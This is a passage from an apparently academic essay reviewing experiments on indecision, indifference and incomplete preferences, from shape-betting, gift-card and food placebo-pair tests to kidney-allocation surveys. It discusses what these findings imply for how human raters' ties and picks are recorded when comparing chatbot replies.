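Halevy and colleagues treat the 30% as a minimum for indecision because an undecided student may give answers that a hedger could give, and the class of hedging preferences the researchers allowed is very broad. The narrower hedging theories that economists commonly use fit only about 10% of the rounds with mixing. Under those theories, the upper ends of the two ranges must add up to no more than 1, but the sum averaged 1.26 when students gave a range.

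Reporting a range also slightly lowers a student's chance of winning. If she reports 0.5 instead of 0.45 to 0.55, she gets the lottery when its chance is above 50% and the bet when it is below, instead of a coin toss between them. This raises her chance of winning by an average of 1.25 percentage points when the lottery's chance is between 45% and 55%. Anyone who worked this out would report a single number even if she was undecided, and the experiment would not detect her indecision.

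Confusion does not seem to explain much of the mixing that fit no complete preference. Three of the rounds had obvious answers, and among the 114 students who got all three right, the share of such mixing was 26%, close to the 30% for everyone. Students also took longer over answers that fit no complete preference, with a median of 40 seconds against 35, so they were probably not rushing.

The 30% also comes from many students, not a small, unusual group. In at least one of the 12 rounds, 73% of students gave a combination of answers that no tested complete preference could explain, and 42% did so in at least three. Only 12% behaved throughout as if they had definite beliefs. Most students could apparently rank some pairs of bets but not others.

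Some of the 30% may reflect a betting habit rather than indecision. People often split their bets in proportion to the odds instead of always backing the likelier side. A student who thinks the left shape is 65% likely to be larger and fills the urn with 65 balls for left would fail the test above without being undecided. The rounds in which students gave single numbers are little help in checking this, because in almost nine out of ten of them the numbers were 1 and 0 or both 0.5. But this habit would not explain why students gave a range at all.

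Halevy and colleagues also tested other explanations. One is that students try to keep their largest possible regret small. Such students would report ranges, but none wider than about 34 percentage points, and the ranges would have to meet other conditions too. The students' ranges were inconsistent with this theory 73% of the time. Theories in which people decide how closely to study the shapes don't explain the ranges either, because such people end up with a definite preference and have no use for a range.

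Truman Bewley's model, in which a person prefers a bet only if it is better according to all of her beliefs, did better. If she believes the chance that the left shape is larger is between 0.4 and 0.7, she must believe the chance for the right shape is between 0.3 and 0.6. The four ends of the two ranges average 0.5, however wide the ranges are. In 51% of the rounds with a range, the average was between 0.49 and 0.51. The researchers advise caution because they did not design the experiment to test this model. A student who put a range around the middle of each scale without much thought would also average 0.5.

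In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) used a two-part experiment to test whether people mix between lotteries to hedge. Fewer than 15% of observations were consistent with the kind of preference that makes hedging attractive. The paper also considers whether people mix because they have a definite preference but choose noisily, or because they are uncertain what they prefer.

Noise could also explain some of the mixing in Toronto. But the students' violations of the condition above averaged 0.14 in rounds with a range, which is large for slips on a slider that moves in steps of 0.01.

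### Squares and rectangles

In the shapes experiment, each student saw a round with two squares and a round with two rectangles whose areas were essentially the same as those of the squares. Students could compare the squares by side length alone, but to compare the rectangles they had to combine two lengths for each shape.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Students bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
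| Both bets worth exactly 0.5 | 50% | 18% |
| At least one bet worth a range | 32% | 54% |
| No tested complete preference fits | 19% | 28% |
| Median time | 39 seconds | 48 seconds |

Students did slightly better than chance on both pairs, and the small difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. If the researchers had recorded only picks, the two pairs would have looked equally hard. But half of the answers about the squares amounted to "fifty-fifty", while most students could not settle on a single value for at least one of the bets on the rectangles.

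The students were uncertain about both pairs in the sense used so far, because one shape in each pair was larger and they did not know which. But they could not always put odds on which it was. A student who values both bets at 0.5 is uncertain about the squares but indifferent between the bets, while a student who answers 0.3 to 0.7 has not settled on what her bet is worth.

Replies A and B are more like the rectangles, because the rater has to combine thoroughness with kindness. If the same happens with text, a rater who is uncertain which of two similar replies is better may often be able to say that the odds are even, but she may be unable to give any odds for two very different replies. One pair of each kind is weak evidence, though, and something else about these images could have affected the results.

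The analogy also breaks down because the shapes have a true answer, which anyone with a ruler could find, and every student had the same goal, to win the money. The experiment therefore tests whether people have precise *beliefs*. It cannot show whether someone is unable to weigh two things she values, since no student had to give up one good thing for another. Experiments on goods or tastes are a better guide to a rater who knows everything about replies A and B and still cannot rank them.

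### Selecting several options, or none

Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, asked participants to choose between gift cards, a choice with no correct answer. The options were six pairs of cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants, with each pair worth £20. Participants at the University of St Andrews saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs and could select as many from each menu as they liked. The forced-choice group had to select at least one pair, and the free-choice group could also click "I'm not choosing now".

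At the end, the computer picked one menu for payment, under rules that made careless answers costly. Everyone started with £2.40 in cash. Participants who had selected some but not all of the pairs made a final choice from the menu. They kept the full £2.40 if they took a pair they had selected, but only £1.20 if they took a different one. Participants who had selected every pair got one at random and kept the £2.40. Those who had declined to choose made their choice at the end and kept £2.10.

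A person who ties the two pairs in a menu by selecting both may get either one. This doesn't matter to her if she is indifferent, but if she prefers one pair, she risks getting the other. People who pay the 30p to decline are assumed to do so because they cannot rank the options.

Gerasimou then asked which of three theories best matched each participant's 50 decisions. In the first, the participant has complete preferences and always selects all her favourites. The other two are the models of incomplete preferences described earlier. In Eliaz and Ok's model, she selects every option that no other option beats, and in Gerasimou's own, she may decline to choose.

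Real choices rarely match any theory perfectly, so Gerasimou counted how many of each participant's decisions would have to change to fit a given theory. Partial matches earned partial credit, so if a theory predicted two pairs and the participant selected only one of them, that counted as half a change. A theory explained a participant's choices well if no more than 5 of the 50 decisions had to change. The standard is demanding, since none of 10,000 simulated people who chose at random needed fewer than about 14 changes.

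About 55% of participants met the standard, 33% with complete preferences and 22% with incomplete ones. The two groups differed a great deal:

| Best explanation | Forced choice (138 people) | Free choice (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | 44% | 22% |
| Selects anything that nothing else beats | 12% | 5% |
| Declines unless something is at least as good as everything else | Not available | 27% |
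| None of these | 44% | 45% |

Of the 37 participants who best fit the theory in which people decline to choose, 30 were indifferent between some pairs of options and unable to rank others. A single "tie" button would have recorded both as the same response.

When the menu had two options, people in the forced-choice group, who could not decline, selected one option in 83.8% of cases and both in 16.2%. People in the free-choice group selected one in 74.5%, selected both in 13.5% and declined in 12.0%. Single picks were thus about 9 percentage points less common in the free-choice group, and ties about 3 points less common. If the two groups were otherwise alike, most people who would have declined picked a single option when they had to choose. This is a rough estimate, because different people took part on different dates. But it suggests that most undecided raters will not use a tie button,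 and that some of the picks in a rating dataset reflect no firmer a preference than the ties do.

Under the payment rules, someone torn between two pairs out of three could select both, choose between them at the end and keep all her cash, whereas declining would have cost her 30p. Selecting two pairs from a larger menu may therefore reflect either indecision or indifference. This could partly explain why people declined in 12% of menus with two options but only 7% of those with three and 4% of those with four.

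Participants might also decline as insurance against changing their minds. A participant would lose £1.20 if she selected one option and took a different one at the end, but only 30p if she declined. Declining therefore costs less on average if she thinks the chance of switching is more than one in four. Someone who expects her tastes to change may still be able to compare the options today.

The classification was not very stable either. When Gerasimou analysed the first and last 25 decisions separately, only 15 of the 74 people in the free-choice group whose choices were well explained by a theory best fit the same one in both halves and overall. Another 17 moved from a theory of incomplete preferences to complete preferences. Twenty-five decisions may be too few to classify someone reliably, and people may also have worked out what they liked as they went along.

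### What forced choices do to consistency

If people decline mainly when they cannot compare the options, the choices they make should be more consistent than those of people who have to choose every time. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues tested this with menus of headsets in *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency* (2022). One group had to choose from each menu, and the other could pay a small cost to defer. The second group made more consistent choices. Most of the people who deferred departed from the standard theory because they sometimes hesitated, and their choices seldom contradicted one another. A theory in which people choose only when one option is at least as good as all the others described most of them better than complete preferences did.

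Gerasimou found the same effect with nearly twice as many menus. In the free-choice group, 17 of 135 people made perfectly consistent choices, compared with 5 of 138 in the forced-choice group. Fourteen of those 17 had declined to choose at least once.

People who skip some menus have fewer chances to contradict themselves, which could partly explain this. Gerasimou checked by simulating people who chose at random from only the menus where a given participant had made a choice. Almost none of the simulated people were perfectly consistent, so making fewer choices cannot explain the 17.

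Consistency does not show why people decline to choose. Someone with complete preferences may avoid difficult comparisons because they take effort, and the easy choices that remain will be more consistent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found some evidence that people who had to choose became more consistent during the experiment, although they received no new information about the headsets. Some of the indecision was therefore probably temporary, like that of a rater who has not yet made up her mind. Having to choose may have helped people find out what they liked.

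### Paying to postpone

Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer had already tried a different approach in 2006, based on Danan's theory that an undecided person strictly prefers to wait. They asked people to choose between lotteries and sure amounts of money, and let them postpone the decision to a later session. Cettolin and Riedl report that people postponed decisions even at a small cost. An indifferent person would have avoided the cost, so Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that their participants were indecisive.

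Accepting a small cost to postpone a choice is good evidence against indifference but much weaker evidence for incomparability. Cettolin and Riedl point out that inferring incomparability requires a link between indecision and a taste for flexibility, and a person can want flexibility for other reasons. Someone may know that she prefers the sure amount today and still wait because she might feel luckier next week. Halevy and colleagues add that her preferences may be unstable or that she may need time to think. They make the same criticism of the experiments with gift cards and headsets, since those also let people choose later. Their own experiment avoids the problem by collecting all three answers in a round at once.

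Still, using lotteries rules out the explanation that a person who waits is waiting for facts about her options. The odds and prizes are on the page, so she can only learn about her own tastes or circumstances.

### Leaving the choice to an algorithm

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, avoided assuming what undecided people do when they have to choose. Participants compared gambles for money and could leave a comparison to an algorithm that learned from their other answers. This resembles a developer discarding a rater's ties and letting a reward model rank the tied replies based on her other choices.

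About 40% of participants said they could not rank some gambles, though they said so infrequently. An indirect measure found incomplete preferences in up to 98% of participants, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. The 40% figure is probably too low, because people may not admit to being undecided when they could give an answer. The indirect measure probably counts some ordinary mistakes as incomplete preferences, since it finds them in almost everyone.

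The assumption is that people delegate a choice when they have no preference. Halevy and colleagues object that participants could not train the algorithm to randomize, so someone who preferred a coin toss to either gamble had a definite preference but no way to teach it to the algorithm. They also object that the payment scheme does not guarantee that honest answers pay the most, so participants had less reason to report indecision accurately than the students who bet on shapes.

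Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most incomplete preferences to imprecise tastes, meaning that participants did not know how much risk they were willing to take for a larger prize. Not knowing how likely each outcome was doesn't explain most of the indecision, because participants with precise beliefs also had trouble deciding, as did those facing gambles with stated odds. Incomplete preferences were about as common in both cases. Participants were also less consistent when they had to choose, as with the headsets and the gift cards.

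This complements the shapes experiment, where tastes could not matter because everyone wanted the same prize. Together, the experiments suggest that people can be undecided either because they cannot say how likely something is or because they cannot say how much they want it.

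## Tests with identical and nearly identical options

Only the participant knows how much she likes a gift card, so an experimenter can't tell whether her answer is wrong. Food researchers get around this by serving the same product twice, which they call a placebo pair. A taster gets two cups of juice from one bottle, labelled with different code numbers, and either says which she prefers or ticks "no preference". Since the juices are identical, everyone should tick "no preference", but most people say they prefer one of the cups.

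### Preferring one of two identical samples

In 1980, Ennis and Collins mailed a large number of consumers two cigarettes each, one from the beginning of a production run and one from the end of the same run. 40% preferred one cigarette, 40% preferred the other, and only 20% reported no preference.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, tested over 2,000 people with identical pairs, using potato chips in the main experiments. About 30% chose "no preference", regardless of where that option appeared on the answer sheet. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, found that most people stated a preference between identical chips, orange juices and cookies. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, gave 96 Americans and 192 Japanese six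 pairs of grapefruit juice samples each, and the two samples were identical in three of the pairs. The Americans chose "no preference" for 24% of the identical pairs and the Japanese for 9%.

Some of these preferences may be honest, since two chips from one bag differ a little and the second sip of juice comes after the first. But these differences don't explain why the share of ties depends on the answer sheet. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three versions of "no preference", up to about 60% of people chose one. Random ticking would produce similar figures, since 33% of the boxes are "no preference" when there is one among three, and 60% when there are three among five. But random ticking can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese tasters would then have ticked "no preference" far more often.

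The wording of the question also matters. In *Paired Preference Tests*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) found that people reported fewer false preferences when asked some questions about buying a product than when asked about liking it. Perhaps a person can believe she likes one product slightly more without believing she would pick it in a shop.

Researchers can also ask for a liking score for each sample and count equal scores as ties. This produced more ties in the American and Korean groups that Jeon and colleagues tested, and slightly more in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. A six-point scale worked best, which Kim and colleagues attribute to it having fewer categories. But scales with fewer points also make accidental matches more common, so the extra ties don't show that tasters noticed the samples were the same. If a taster's two scores each fall at random on one of three neighbouring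 points, they match a third of the time, and with two points, half the time.

Someone who gets two samples and the question "which do you prefer?" may reasonably suppose that the samples differ. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. Researchers sometimes screen tasters with a placebo pair of identical samples, keeping only those who answer "no preference", but Xia, Rivera-Quintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, note that this tends to leave only 20–35% of the tasters. They kept 80–90% by using unusual instructions and questions that hinted the other way. The increase presumably came from the different hint rather than from better perception, and the same hint might lead some people to hide a real preference.

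### How many ties to expect

A company that compares two recipes needs to know how many ties identical samples would have produced. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (2014), Christensen, Ennis and colleagues call the proportions expected from identical samples the "identicality norm", which can depend on the type of product.

Suppose the norm predicts that, of 200 tasters, 70 will prefer each recipe and 60 will have no preference. In the actual test, 85 prefer each recipe and 30 have no preference. The recipes are equally popular overall, but there are half as many ties as the norm predicts. This suggests that the tasters fall into two groups with opposite tastes.

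The wrong norm can produce this result by mistake. If 200 Japanese tasters compared two cups of the same grapefruit juice, about 18 would report no preference. The American norm predicts 48, so an analyst who used it would wrongly conclude that the tasters fell into two groups with opposite preferences. Christensen and colleagues also found that an earlier statistical test based on these norms gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample.

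*Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, by Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020), calls the tilt towards stating a preference "preference bias". Another remedy for it is to ask twice. *Duo-Trio Difference-Preference Test with Two Replications* (2015), a study of 208 consumers of fermented milk, treated answers that changed between two rounds as "no preference". Someone who picks at random will repeat her answer half the time, so repetition alone would catch only about half of such people.

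Ties are still uncommon when the samples differ slightly. *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (2015), a research abstract from the sensory-testing software company Compusense, reports on 100 consumers who compared 7% with 8% sugar solutions and full-salt with reduced-salt products. Under 30% chose "no preference". Some of them could tell the samples apart and others couldn't, so the answer sometimes meant that a person didn't mind the difference and sometimes that they hadn't noticed it.

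### "Equal" and "doubtful"

Some answer sheets combine having no preference and tasting no difference in one option. In a 2024 study of fish powder, *Evaluating Microbiological Safety, Sensory Quality, and Packaging for Online Market Success*, tasters could tick "no preference/both the same", although a person can taste a difference and not care about it.

Psychologists argued over a similar merger a century ago. In early experiments on perception, people compared two weights or two lines and could answer that neither seemed greater. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) notes that Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, used this third answer widely. He suggested counting each undecided answer as half right and half wrong, much as Christiano and colleagues later counted a tie as half a vote for each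 video clip.

Fechner's method treats "equal" and "doubtful" as the same answer. The reason to combine them is that both occur between "heavier" and "lighter". But "equal" describes the weights, while "doubtful" describes the person lifting them, which is the reason to keep them separate. Edwin Boring thought this made "doubtful" harmful, and in 1921 he called it an "attitudinal seducer" because he feared it would distract people from reporting what they perceived.

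A much later experiment supports the view that the answers differ. Sixty students judged rectangles containing varying numbers of bright dots. Half of them sorted the rectangles into sparse and dense, and could answer "uncertain" to skip a hard one. The others sorted them into sparse, middle and dense. When the experimenters allowed only half a second per answer, the range of densities that drew "uncertain" shrank from about six levels to three, while "middle" answers became no rarer. This suggests that people can answer "middle" directly from what they see, but have to notice that they can't tell before they answer "uncertain".

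If the same holds for text, a rater in a hurry will click "can't tell" less often but "equal" about as often as before. The analogy is loose, though, because "middle" was the correct answer for some rectangles and did not mean that two things were equal.

People also differ in how readily they admit doubt. *The uncertain response in humans and animals* (1997) describes perception tasks in which people and two rhesus monkeys could decline to make a judgment. People mostly declined when the judgment was hard, but one person seldom used the option and used it badly. The monkeys varied in the same way. The number of ties in a set of answers therefore depends partly on who gave them.

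### The indecision model

A recorded answer results from what a person perceived, how she decided and which button she pressed. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's *indecision model* tries to separate these. It works like this:

1. Each stimulus produces an internal impression of its strength. Impressions vary from one occasion to the next and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.
2. The person compares the impressions by subtraction. Call the result *D*, the impression of the second stimulus minus the impression of the first.
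3. She has two boundaries, δ₁ and δ₂. If *D* is below δ₁ she judges the first stimulus stronger, and if it is above δ₂ she judges the second stronger. In between, she is undecided.
4. She presses a button, occasionally the wrong one.

This resembles Luce's semiorder, with random variation added and boundaries that may be lopsided. If Δ is the average value of *D*, and Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, then

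$$P(\text{undecided}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta_2 - \Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\delta_1 - \Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. The last term of the formula is the chance of judging the first stimulus stronger, and the remaining probability is the chance of judging the second stronger.

Here are the model's predictions for a decisive person, with boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5, and a cautious one, with boundaries at −1.5 and 1.5:

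| Person | Stimuli | First | Undecided | Second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Identical | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Decisive | Second stronger by 0.5 | 24% | 26% | 50% |
| Cautious | Identical | 14% | 71% | 14% |
| Cautious | Second stronger by 0.5 | 8% | 68% | 24% |

The decisive person's answers to identical stimuli look much like the potato chip results. Making one stimulus stronger hardly changes the number of ties and mainly affects how the remaining answers divide. Moving the boundaries changes the number of ties greatly.

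Food scientists use a closely related model. *A Thurstonian model and statistical inference* estimates two quantities from ordinary and placebo pairs: the perceived difference between products, *d*′, and the criterion for reporting a preference, τ. If τ is the distance from zero to each boundary, the 24% of ties among the American juice drinkers implies a τ of about 0.43, and the 9% among the Japanese implies about 0.16. The juice was the same, so on this model the two groups differed in how large a difference they needed to perceive before reporting a preference.

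### What happens to guesses

For forced choices, the indecision model adds a number κ, the chance that an undecided person guesses "first", so that the first stimulus gets

$$P(\text{first}) = p_{\text{first}} + \kappa \, p_{\text{undecided}},$$

leaving out slips of the finger. Suppose the cautious person guesses "first" 70% of the time. For identical stimuli, she will choose the first one in 0.14 + 0.7 × 0.71, or about 64%, of trials. Someone who is never undecided but has a single boundary at 0.5 instead of 0 would also choose it 64% of the time. Forced choices can hardly tell these people apart, even over a whole series of stimuli.

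García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana simulated 2,000 sets of answers to compare the formats. They recovered the boundaries well from three-answer data and very poorly from two-answer data, although both formats used the same number of trials. A format with only "same" and "different" fell in between. The simulated people followed the indecision model, so the results show that a third answer helps if the model is right, but they don't test the model itself.

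*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (2019) examined 19 sets of clockwise-or-anticlockwise choices in which people leaned towards one answer. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, a simpler model with no undecided zone did better than the indecision model in 18 sets, and in all 19 when the indecision model had symmetrical boundaries. This is weak evidence that nobody was undecided, because people had only two answers to choose from, and if two models fit such data about equally well, the measure favours the one with fewer parameters.

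García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also point to an inconsistency in the standard theory. It assumes that people always perceive a winner when they must choose, but sometimes perceive none when they may answer "same". Yet experimenters tell people in forced-choice tests to guess when they can't decide. Forced choice remains common, and *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science* (2025) still defines the paired comparison test as a forced choice.

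### Reading picks and ties between close options

The grapefruit juice results show roughly how weak a pick can be as evidence of a preference. Americans stated a preference in 76% of the identical pairs. So even if everyone with a real preference states it, a pick is only about 1.3 times as likely from someone who has a preference as from someone who doesn't. For the Japanese tasters, the figure is 1.1. Repeated picks of the same option, with the order reversed, are much better evidence.

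The cautious person in the table above reports a tie for 71% of identical pairs and 68% of slightly different ones, so her ties mostly reflect her caution and are almost no help in deciding whether two options are equal.

A person's failure to identify a difference also does not prove that she has no preference. In an experiment with two samples of distilled water and one of tap water, people chose the tap water as their favourite more consistently than they picked it out as the odd one. Geelhoed, MacRae and Ennis (1994), in *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity*, conclude that preference is more consistent only if the task can be modelled as a forced choice, so the result may reflect the difficulty of the two tasks rather than a special sensitivity of preference.

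### Options that differ in kind

These findings apply to replies A and A+, where a rater may miss the one corrected mistake, but not to A and B, whose difference is obvious.

We can call a preference between two cups of the same juice false because we know the cups are the same. For replies A and B, nobody knows the correct ranking, and if the replies are incomparable, there isn't one. The indecision model doesn't help here, because it assumes that the person has placed both options on one scale and is undecided when the gap between them is small. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether thoroughness and kindness fit on one scale.

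A developer could include identical replies in a batch to learn a rater's habits. With fixed, symmetrical boundaries, the model predicts ties will be most common when the options are identical. If the rater ties 28% of identical pairs and 60% of pairs like A and B, those boundaries can't explain the extra ties, but a threshold that varies from pair to pair could.

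## What raters report in surveys and annotation data

The juice tasters only ticked a box, so nobody knows what they had in mind. Researchers who study moral choices have asked people harder questions, and some have also asked them to talk through their answers. Much of this work concerns kidney transplants. A member of the public has to say which of two patients should get a hospital's only kidney. Computer scientists collect these answers because they hope to build allocation systems that reflect public values, much as developers train chatbots on raters' clicks. The task resembles comparing replies A and B, since the patients differ in several ways and there is no answer key.

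### Flipping a coin for a kidney

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed two groups of online participants the same 15 pairs of patients, listing each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of child dependents. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient. The 62 in the other could also choose "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 answers, about 30%.

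An analyst with only the second group's answers might try to work out how the group would have voted without the coin. McElfresh and colleagues tried two common methods. One drops the coin flips, and the other counts each flip as half a vote for each patient.

| Answers | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Group that had to choose | 83% |
| Group with the coin, flips dropped | 89% |
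| Group with the coin, flips split in half | 77% |

Compared with the forced votes, dropping the coin flips exaggerates the majority and splitting them understates it. If the groups were otherwise alike, and offering the coin didn't change the votes of people who picked a patient, about 71% of those who chose the coin would have voted for the more popular patient if forced to choose. Exact indifference doesn't explain this lean unless indifferent people tend to break ties the same way.

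For one pair, 35 of the 62 people flipped the coin, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. In the group without the coin, 54 of 60 chose the more popular patient. A dataset of forced choices would therefore show 90% agreement on this pair, even though most people who had the coin flipped it.

McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most chose a coin flip when that was an option. None of the four readings fits this well. People could see the difference, and nearly all would break the tie the same way. They had nothing to find out and nothing to weigh against the extra drink. They probably thought one drink a week was too small a difference to decide who gets a kidney.

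The wording of the option also matters, because "flip a coin" is an instruction to the hospital rather than a description of the respondent's state of mind. Someone who slightly prefers one patient may still think a lottery is fairer, or may not want to be responsible for the other patient's death. Someone who cannot compare the patients may find a coin toss frivolous and pick a patient anyway. The 30% is therefore not an estimate of how often people could not decide.

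In a larger study, 132 people each judged 40 random pairs of patients and could choose a coin flip instead of either patient, but 26 never did. McElfresh and colleagues tried to explain the other 106 people's answers with five rules, each based on scores for how strongly a person favours a patient or a patient's features.

| The person flips the coin when | People this rule fits best |
|---|---|
| the patients' scores are close | 29 |
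| the patients' scores are far apart | 11 |
| both scores are high | 22 |
| both scores are low | 8 |
| neither patient is better in every respect | 0 |

Other models best fit the remaining 36. For 30 of them, the best-fitting model was a neural network, which typically matched the answers it had trained on almost perfectly but predicted new ones no better than guessing.

Only 29 people followed the pattern analysts usually assume, in which a tie means the options are close. Another 30 seemed to respond to how good or bad both patients were, which "both good" and "both bad" buttons record in chatbot comparisons. These counts are rough because the researchers fit each person's rule from only 20 answers. For 11 people, the best-fitting rule was to flip a coin when one patient was far better, which makes little sense, so some of the other matches are probably accidents too.

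The last rule comes closest to incomparability, but it is an extreme version. With three features, a random patient is better or worse than another on all of them only about a quarter of the time, so someone who followed the rule strictly would flip the coin in the other three quarters of cases. The rule's failure doesn't count against milder kinds of conflict, such as a range of acceptable weights. McElfresh and colleagues also link the rule about close scores to Chang's parity, but parity is not a matter of small differences, so their experiment did not test it.

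### The same question up to twenty times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) repeated some questions instead of offering a coin flip. People chose between patients in 60 pairs per session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, which analyzed 52 people, six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. Three were easy pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and three were hard. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to notice.

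Stability was the share of a person's answers to a pair that went to the patient she picked more often. It could range from 50% to 100%, where 100% means she never changed her answer. Average stability was above 99% for each easy pair and between 86% and 88% for the hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people sometimes chose differently on the same pair. On one hard pair, they spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. They also had to confirm every choice in a pop-up window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

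The gap between a person's scores for the two patients was a better predictor of whether they changed their answer. Boerstler and colleagues estimated these scores by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, which gave the weight that person put on each feature. On the hard pairs, people with a smaller gap changed their answers more often, and the correlation between the gap and stability was 0.43.

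When someone's answer changes but nothing else has, the forced choice may have hidden a tie. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some people may be indifferent, so their choices vary from day to day although their way of deciding stays the same. They also mention weak or uncertain preferences and passing moods. The link between changed answers and closeness seems to favour indifference or a threshold, but the model gives each person a single set of weights. If someone accepts a range of weights, her fitted weights would probably fall near the middle of it. A pair on which different weights in her range favour different patients would then appear close even if she found the patients incomparable.

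Stable answers don't prove that someone has a preference, either. A person who cannot compare two patients may always fall back on the same rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever has waited longer, and will then look decided.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's different sessions. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, only a little more than the roughly 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement within one person comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even an artificial rater who applied one fixed rule reached only 89%. But people still agreed with themselves less than a fixed rule would predict.

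### What people say while deciding

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public to find out why these choices are hard. Each person talked through three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler's study, where people had often changed their answers to them. In one, patient A would gain 10 years of life and has a dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years and has none. Twelve of the 20 chose A.

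One participant chose A because ten more years could see a child through to adulthood, then added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." People can feel terrible about a decision and still think it was the better one, and this participant had a reason for choosing A and acted on it. So the remark may not show incomparability, although it sounds like it and Flanigan and Si treat it as an example of conflict.

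Another participant called the pair really difficult and said, "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". This participant seems to have chosen B to get out of a tie, but a dataset would record the choice as an ordinary vote for B. The remark fits either uncertainty or incomparability, since the participant did not say whether there was a right answer.

A third participant said that "the positives and negatives cancel each other out" and chose the patient who had waited longer. This is the closest any participant came to describing indifference. But if waiting time was already among the positives and negatives, it could not also break an exact tie. The participant may have meant only that neither patient was clearly ahead.

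Another participant gave each patient points, found that the totals were "equal" and still struggled to say who should get the kidney. An indifferent person would have had no reason to struggle. The points may have left out something that mattered, or the participant may not have trusted them. This participant and three others wanted more information and said it might change their judgment, which fits uncertainty.

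A few remarks are harder to classify. One participant refused to count two dependents as worse than one because "the suffering is enormous in both situations", so the number of dependents stopped mattering once both patients had some. The same participant applied a threshold to waiting time, ignoring a difference of two years as too small. Another participant was still forming a preference during the interview, first saying that a patient's working hours should not matter and then using them as a sign of quality of life.

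One person compared years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. This rule can produce a cycle. Suppose "close" means within five years, and patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, B would gain 14 and has one, and C would gain 18 and has none. The rule ranks A above B and B above C, because the years are close and the dependents decide. But it ranks C above A, because a difference of eight years is not close. No utility function, set of utility functions or fixed threshold can represent these preferences, even though the person never reports a tie.

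When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that giving each feature a weight was closest to what they did. When asked for the weights, they could say which features counted more but not by how much. One would expect this of people who accept a range of weights, but also of people who have exact weights and cannot put numbers on them.

Flanigan and Si searched the 20 transcripts for signs of indecision, both by hand and with a language model. They counted five signs: saying the choice was difficult, correcting oneself, going back and forth between the patients, hedging before choosing, and showing discomfort with having to choose. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign, and 8 showed signs on at least two of their three pairs.

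The count of 18 probably overestimates how many people were truly undecided, because people also say "I guess" and "probably" about choices they are sure of. The interviewers asked for reasons, which encourages people to talk through both sides, and they picked two of the pairs for being hard. The signs also don't separate the four readings. The instructions for coding the transcripts give "I'm torn", "I'm not sure" and "it's close" as examples of the same sign, although they suggest conflict, uncertainty and something near indifference.

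### A tie and a split vote

A researcher who averages many people's answers can lose sight of whether anyone was undecided at all. Suppose 100 raters compare replies A and B, and an analyst counts each tie as half a vote for each reply. Three very different groups would produce about the same result:

| Group | Votes | A's share | If the same people vote again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent and says so | 100 ties | 50% | 100 ties |
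| Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | 50 for A, 50 for B | 50% | Nobody changes |
| Everyone is undecided and guesses | About 50 for each | About 50% | About half change |

A Bradley–Terry model assigns A and B about the same utility in all three cases. The first group would be happy with either reply, but half of the second group will get the reply they like less, whichever one the chatbot gives.

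The pair with 10 and 20 years of life shows that this is a practical problem. In Boerstler's study, patient A received 52.9% of the votes, which looks like a tie, but average stability on this pair was 86.4%. If everyone had been guessing, stability would have been about 59%, since a person who guesses 20 times will usually favour one side a little by luck. Two answers from the same person would match roughly three times in four, compared with half the time for two different people. Most people had a usual choice, but they disagreed about which patient it should be.

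A split vote can also produce the same pattern as a small-improvement test. In the second group above, nearly everyone would prefer A+ to A, but one corrected mistake might change hardly anyone's mind about B. The combined votes would then show a clear win for A+ over A and a tie between B and each of them. An analyst who treated the group as one person would see a gap in its preferences, even though every rater's preferences are complete. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the permissible rankings in their model to the members of a jury, so we should expect a real jury to produce the same pattern. A researcher has to look at each person's answers separately to tell whether individuals have gaps in their preferences or the raters disagree with each other.

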